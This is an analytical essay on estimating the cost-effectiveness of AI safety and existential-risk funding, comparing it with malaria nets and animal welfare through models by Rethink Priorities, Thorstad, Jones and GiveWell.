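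The errors in this field are large enough for the optimizer's curse to affect which grants get made. Suppose three projects each truly cost $300 million per basis point, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. By Smith and Winkler's arithmetic, applied on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the three estimates will typically be about $42 million. A funder willing to pay up to $100 million per basis point would approve that project, though its true cost is three times the limit.

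A former GiveWell research analyst brought the optimizer's curse to effective altruists' attention in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), arguing that they underrated it. One reader added that when some estimates are much less reliable than others, the curse can also make people predictably choose the wrong option, because the least reliable estimates produce the most extreme scores. This is a particular worry when a funder compares speculative AI projects with better-understood ones.

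Verbal arguments are prone to exaggeration too, as Zhang pointed out, so leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the error. He also thought grantmakers would get better at judging models, and that overfunding seed-stage projects does little harm because later funders can be more sceptical before they spend tens or hundreds of millions. That depends on later funders making their own estimates, since a funder who reuses the applicant's model will repeat its mistakes.

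A funder can correct numerical estimates by starting with an expected price for projects of the same type and moving each estimate towards it, with the least reliable estimates moving furthest. Suppose the funder expects a price of about $300 million and thinks that true prices vary as much as the errors do. The $42 million estimate then moves halfway on a logarithmic scale, to about $112 million, and the project narrowly misses the bar. The expected price is itself a guess, however. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a cruder correction in a 2026 model for comparing causes. Under some of the model's viewpoints, simulated results in the top 2.5% count for less, and the organisation describes that threshold as a judgment call.

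A comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction to the curse, recommends comparing several rough lines of argument instead of depending on one calculation. GiveWell has far better data than anyone estimating microdooms, yet the comment notes that even GiveWell does not judge programmes solely on estimated cost-effectiveness.

### Work that might increase the risk

None of Jurkovic's models can produce a negative result, because each assumes that the field lowers risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about advanced AI, objected to the same assumption in a comment on Hazem's calculator. He wrote that a person working on AI will easily have a large effect, but that it is hard to make that effect good. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it takes attention from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false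 hope.

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, called possible harm the biggest thing missing from the calculator. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that work on current models may crowd out research on more powerful ones. Sempere raises a related worry about publicity, because people concerned about AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the success of those companies attracted less scrupulous imitators.

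Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8% instead of 10%. But if doubling the staff is as likely to raise the risk as to cut it, the expected cut is zero, however much influence the field has. Dickens thought adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why past work did harm and how to avoid doing more. He advised people not to start a career in AI safety without such a theory.

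The cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 includes a chance of harm. Mo Putera, another commenter, quoted its default settings for a small AI project. The project has a 96.4% chance of doing nothing. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, by 30% as much as a success would lower it. The expected reduction is therefore

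3.6% × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 2.2%

of what a success would achieve. Ignoring harm would give 2.5%, so on these settings harm makes little difference to expected value, though it weighs more with a donor who dislikes risk. The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the harm. If failures did as much damage as successes did good, the expected benefit would be 43% lower than if harm were impossible, and if they did about 2.3 times as much, nothing would be left.

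Rethink Priorities' staff could not agree on the defaults and told users to put "very little trust" in them, so the defaults can't show that AI safety work is good on balance. Sempere suggests restricting grants to work that is unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He concedes that this doesn't address the danger of drawing attention to how powerful AI could be. He also considers the possibility that AI is already so prominent that more attention would do little further damage.

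Similar doubts arise outside AI. A reader of Buhl's study estimated that preventing food shocks worldwide after a loss of sunlight would raise humanity's future potential by 38 basis points, with a range from −74 to 201. The reader thought relief could give countries with poor social and economic conditions more global influence, and assumed, with significant uncertainty, that this would be bad.

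### What evaluators use instead

Few evaluators publish direct estimates of the risk an organisation removes. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (September 2025) asked for public figures such as "$10 million to this group would cut extinction risk by 0.01%". Dickens replied that no such service existed, and that anyone making the estimates would have to invent highly uncertain inputs, and readers would disagree widely about them. He still thought people should attempt more such estimates. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, added that estimates go out of date quickly, because a line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years and an organisation that works with one political party can lose much of its value after an election.

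Sempere recommends measuring intermediate outputs, such as research papers, policy engagement and mentoring, adjusted for quality. Some of these allow a near-experiment, as when a fellowship compares the later careers of applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. Most assessments published in 2025 and 2026 took this narrower form. Longview Philanthropy's account of its 2025 grants describes what the recipients did, including bringing skilled people into government and testing whether AI systems could speed up biological misuse. Longview also estimates cost-effectiveness when it advises large donors. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety, but as of April 2026 it had no similar work planned.

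A funder can use intermediate outputs to choose between two research fellowships, but choosing between a fellowship and a YouTube channel requires some estimate of how much each output lowers the risk, which is the original problem. Sempere has little faith in scorecards, another common substitute, because a project that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as valuable. He accepts expert judgement in moderation because there aren't yet enough good estimates to replace it.

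Rethink Priorities has kept to explicit numbers. In May 2026 it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its *Frequently asked questions* defends this approach on the grounds that people who never write a number down can overlook the difference between a 1% and a 0.001% chance of success. The organisation acknowledges that how much a project can reduce extinction risk remains an uncertain assumption. Neel Nanda, replying to Trazzi, proposed that evaluators state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions were true. Rethink Priorities' public tool partly allows this, since donors can enter their own moral views, attitudes to risk and expectations about AI, but they cannot change the underlying cost-effectiveness estimate for each fund.

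## Comparing AI safety with malaria nets and other causes

A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to convert risk into lives. The simplest conversion counts only the eight billion people alive now and assumes that a catastrophe would kill them all. Removing one microdoom then saves 8,000 lives in expectation, worth $40 million at GiveWell's benchmark of $5,000 per life. Removing a basis point of risk is worth $4 billion, a little more than Khorton's estimate of $3.5 billion, which assumed a smaller population.

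By this count, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than nets if it removes a basis point of existential risk for less than $4 billion. Sempere's median price for AI safety research, about $27 million per basis point, equals $33 per life, 150 times cheaper than nets. With similar numbers in mind, Jurkovic suggested that if GiveWell cared only about the number of lives saved, it would probably recommend only AI safety organisations.

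However, the conversion overstates the benefit of AI safety relative to malaria nets. Some existential catastrophes would leave many people alive. The people alive today will also grow old and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of them, and those few would lose fewer years of life. Nets largely save young children, who have most of their lives ahead of them.

### Whether the case needs future people

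Several writers on the EA Forum had argued that existential risk deserves priority even if future people have no moral weight. Eli Lifland tested the claim with rough figures. For AI, Lifland used an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%, and assumed 30 years of spending and Ord's 10% risk from AI. Spending $3 billion would then cut the risk by 1% of 10%, or ten basis points, and save eight million people alive today at $375 each. If the estimate meant one percentage point instead, each life would cost $37.50.

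Lifland compared this estimate for AI safety with $4,500 per life saved through malaria nets and a very rough $450 for the equivalent of a human life through animal welfare. AI safety was about 12 times as cost-effective as nets and about level with animal welfare. For biosecurity, a published estimate implied $104,000 per life, which its authors considered conservative, while Lifland's own optimistic guess was $1,000. Because the inputs were so uncertain, Lifland treated causes as roughly equal even if their estimates differed by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and concluded that making existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people.

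Ignoring future people also changes which dangers look most important. Lifland estimated that work against nuclear war might save a life for $1,250, although such a war would usually leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. A donor who cares only about present people has little reason to put preventing extinction ahead of preventing a war that kills five billion.

One of the writers Lifland was answering thought $30 million could surely buy much more than one microdoom. Lifland did not find this obvious, since $30 million per microdoom is $3 billion per basis point, only three times the top of Zhang's range. A commenter added that the world will probably spend tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the coming decades, and that returns may by then be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. Lifland's $375 per life would then become $3,750 to $37,500, and malaria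 nets could easily save lives for less. The commenter still thought existential risk would rank first for anyone who valued all future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one.

### Rethink Priorities' twelve scenarios

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities built a fuller comparison in 2023. It counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the deaths of today's young adults' grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren, and assumes that population and quality of life stay near present levels. It gives no weight to anyone later. Duffy imagined twelve ways a $100 million project might turn out, using four inputs:

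- the chance that the project has any effect on existential risk
- the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good
- the size of a bad effect relative to a good one
- the basis points removed per billion dollars if the project succeeds

A bad effect is 0.1 to 1 times as large as a good one in the scenarios with a 20% chance of any effect, and 0.1 to 0.6 times as large in the others. The last column gives years of healthy life saved per $1,000.

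| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance it is good | Basis points per $1bn if good | Expected basis points per $1bn | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
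| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Take Scenario 5. An average success of about four basis points per billion dollars, and an average failure 0.3 times as large, reproduce its expected value:

0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.3) × 4 ≈ 1.5 basis points per $1 billion

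A $100 million project therefore removes 0.15 basis points of risk, or 15 microdooms. At that rate, $1 billion removes 1.5 basis points. Over 150 years, a population of eight billion lives a total of 1.2 trillion years, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million years, or 180 years per $1,000. Duffy's simulation, which also counts smaller catastrophes, gives 200 years per $1,000.

In the same model, the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, saves 19.1 healthy years per $1,000. To be ten times as good as nets, a project therefore has to remove about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars, or roughly $670 million per basis point. A project matches nets at ten times that price, nearly $7 billion per basis point. This is higher than the $4 billion from the simpler conversion because the model counts several generations.

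Duffy treats causes within a factor of ten of each other as competitive, so malaria nets can compete with AI safety in the first three scenarios. Duffy considers scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they assume far larger reductions in risk than even optimistic researchers expect.

Animal welfare is a stronger competitor to AI safety, though its estimated cost-effectiveness depends on how much an animal's experience counts relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' estimates give a hen an average weight of 0.29 if it is sentient. Duffy also tried weights of 0.01 to 0.04.

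| Healthy years per $1,000 | Rethink Priorities' weights | Lower weights |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,132 | 73 |
| Less ammonia on shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |

With the higher weights, cage-free campaigns outscore all nine scenarios that Duffy does not dismiss. With the lower weights, only Scenarios 7 and 9 of those nine beat the campaigns by more than ten times. The model includes hens in the value of the campaigns but not in the value of human survival, so the comparison is not quite even-handed. As a commenter on Lifland's post noted, human extinction would also end factory farming. For a donor who gives hens a weight of 0.29 and ignores future people, this might greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction.

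Duffy lists other assumptions that favor one side or the other. Every existential-risk project in the model does good on average, and none can do more harm by failing than good by succeeding. In favor of nets, the model assumes that money spent on them always achieves something. The twelve scenarios are hypothetical, so a donor can use them to see what a project would have to achieve, but not whether any real project achieves it.

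### Aversion to making things worse

Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, so a donor who maximises expected value would be nearly indifferent between them. An effect has a 10% chance of being harmful in Scenario 4 and a 45% chance in Scenario 5, but successes are about twice as large in Scenario 5.

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, an overview of the research series that includes Duffy's model, describes donors who especially dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm. Duffy modeled this attitude with two formulas that give those outcomes extra weight. At low levels of aversion, Scenario 4 falls from 188 healthy years per $1,000 to about 2 under one formula and 30 under the other. Scenario 5 falls from 200 to roughly −60 and −40, so the donor would rather do nothing. The value of malaria nets barely changes. Every scenario with a 45% chance of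 backfiring turns negative under both formulas, and Scenario 7 turns negative under one of them, despite its 90% chance of doing good.

These formulas penalize existential-risk work heavily because they count a project as a failure unless it actually prevents a catastrophe. When Duffy instead judged projects by how they change the probability of catastrophe, Scenario 5 stayed positive, at about 40 healthy years per $1,000 even under the stronger aversion tested. The projects that combine a 20% chance of any effect with a 45% chance of backfiring turned negative. The case for a cautious donor to fund AI safety work therefore depends heavily on how likely the work is to backfire, which nobody has measured.

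### What future generations add

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that counting everyone who might live doesn't necessarily settle the comparison in favour of reducing existential risk, even if humanity could last for millions of years. Preventing a catastrophe this century only gives humanity the chance to face the next century's dangers, so the higher the continuing risk, the shorter the future that prevention can be expected to save.

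In Thorstad's simplest model, each century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount Δp adds Δp × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If a century consists of eight billion lives of 100 years each and r is 20%, one microdoom (a one-in-a-million reduction in risk) is worth 40,000 lives, or $200 million at $5,000 per life. That is only five times what it would be worth if we counted this century alone.

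If future centuries are more valuable than this one, reducing existential risk now is worth more, but not enormously more. A project that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 0.1v in the simple model, 0.5v if the value of a century rises in proportion to its distance from now, and 4.5v if it rises with the square of that distance.

The future becomes far more valuable under the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries at risk r and then drops to a permanent level s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

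fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The second term is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160, but its formula and table both give 16.

A commenter on the EA Forum used this result to price a microdoom. A tenth of a 20% risk is two percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms, and 16 centuries of eight billion lives are 128 billion lives. Each microdoom is therefore worth 6.4 million lives, or $32 billion at $5,000 each. That is 800 times the figure for present lives, and the commenter thought that microdooms must be available for less. The calculation follows correctly from Thorstad's model, but it uses assumptions that he doubts. Other assumptions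 in the same formula give very different values:

| Lives per microdoom | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later risk of 1% per century | 650,000 | 140,000 | 40,000 |
| Later risk of 0.1% | 6.4 million | 1.1 million | 40,000 |
| Later risk of 0.01% | 64 million | 11 million | 40,000 |

Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. If new technology makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to their governments, well short of the change required. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which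 richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger and assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.

The paper sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance if one capable system manages every other risk. This is a large omission for a donor considering AI safety, since many people who work on it expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the chance that AI would virtually eliminate extinction risk is far from trivial, and even a small chance greatly raises the value of a microdoom. If someone gives the two-century, 0.1% version a 1% probability and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century, a microdoom is worth about 104,000 lives, 13 times the figure from counting only people alive today.

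Bentham's Bulldog goes much further by allowing for futures with 10^52 people. A 0.01% chance of such a future contributes 10^48 expected lives, which is still far more than malaria nets could save after dividing by a few hundred or a few thousand. A commenter replied that the argument for longtermism then requires donors to believe both that dangerous technology threatens a large future and that technology can eliminate nearly all other risks, and that many funders will find this much less attractive.

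Vasco Grilo, who once accepted the standard argument, objects in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* to multiplying a reduction in extinction risk by the expected number of future lives. With a typical funding bar of $460 million per basis point and an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, this method implies that each dollar saves about 3 × 10^39 lives. That is true only if preventing extinction in the next few decades raises the probability of every other future in proportion, including the vast ones. Grilo expects most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than early extinction. Similarly, a pen missing from a desk is probably somewhere in the house, and it would be absurd to think it equally likely to be anywhere that light could have reached in the meantime.

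Grilo is right that the usual calculation assumes this effect on the distant future without demonstrating it. But Grilo's alternative is itself a strong assumption. In the worked example, the change in probability shrinks exponentially with the number of lives a future contains, so the effect on vast futures is practically zero. Yet the likely result of preventing extinction in 2050 need not be a future with almost as little value. If humanity avoids an AI catastrophe in 2050, it probably won't die out in 2051, and its prospects should resemble those of any civilisation that has reached that point.

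### Why American lives cost $10 million

Economists can justify large spending on AI risk without counting future people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average annual output per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

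Jones assumes in the main case that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and that spending can eliminate half of it, and finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its output each year to reduce the risk. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averages 8.1%, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it.

Jones's recommended spending of 15.8% of income is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. On an income of $85,000, ten years of spending at that rate costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which would inflate the recommended spending.

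The $10 million price doesn't depend on that calculation. Valuing about 340 million American lives at $10 million each makes a one-basis-point reduction in risk worth $340 billion, compared with $4 billion for the whole world at GiveWell's benchmark. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) shared the paper on the EA Forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, and a commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save a life for about 2,000 times less than $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was trying to persuade policymakers in the terms they normally use.

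The $10 million figure measures how much Americans will give up to make their own deaths slightly less likely, while the $5,000 figure is the lowest price at which a donor can reliably save a life anywhere. Suppose a project reduces existential risk at $20 billion per basis point. It saves American lives for about $590,000 each, so a US agency should approve it even if the agency counts only Americans. It saves lives worldwide for $25,000 each, so a donor who counts only present people would save five times as many by buying nets. Jones's argument can therefore show that a government spends too little on AI safety, but not that this donor should fund it instead of nets.

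### Weak evidence against strong evidence

Every comparison so far treats an expected life saved by AI safety as equal to one saved by a net, although the evidence for the two is very different. Randomised trials support nets, whereas Zhang has said that much of the thinking behind his own numbers came from a single afternoon. He has also said that the main question in such comparisons is how heavily to penalise a lack of rigour.

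GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) argues for heavily penalizing weak estimates. One of its examples is the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. GiveWell would move weak estimates towards the donor's prior expectation, which is the same correction used for the optimizer's curse. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, the result is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

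This can make a larger claim less persuasive than a smaller one. Suppose a donor expects actions to have a value of around zero, with a standard deviation of one, and somebody claims that an action has a value of X, with a standard error also of X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 counts for about 0.1 and a claim of 100 for about 0.01. GiveWell presents this as protection against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

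The result depends on how the donor expects the value of projects to be distributed. If the donor assumes a normal distribution, a project 100 times better than usual is almost impossible. If the donor thinks projects often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, a logarithmic scale fits better. On that scale, if an estimate that AI safety is 100 times as good as nets is as uncertain as the donor's prior, it would shrink to about 10 times, and AI safety would still look better than nets. GiveWell allows for either scale.

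Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* defends speculative grants, arguing that "requiring strong evidence would rule out most novel work". The funder cites unconventional grants that led to the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the first effective polio vaccine. It also concedes that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

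The reply rebuts a rule that only proven projects deserve money, but GiveWell's formula is less strict. It discounts weak evidence without excluding it, so a speculative project can still rank first if its estimate is high enough and not too unreliable. The historical examples also differ from AI safety because their success was visible. The polio vaccine prevented polio, so its funders could learn that they had judged well.
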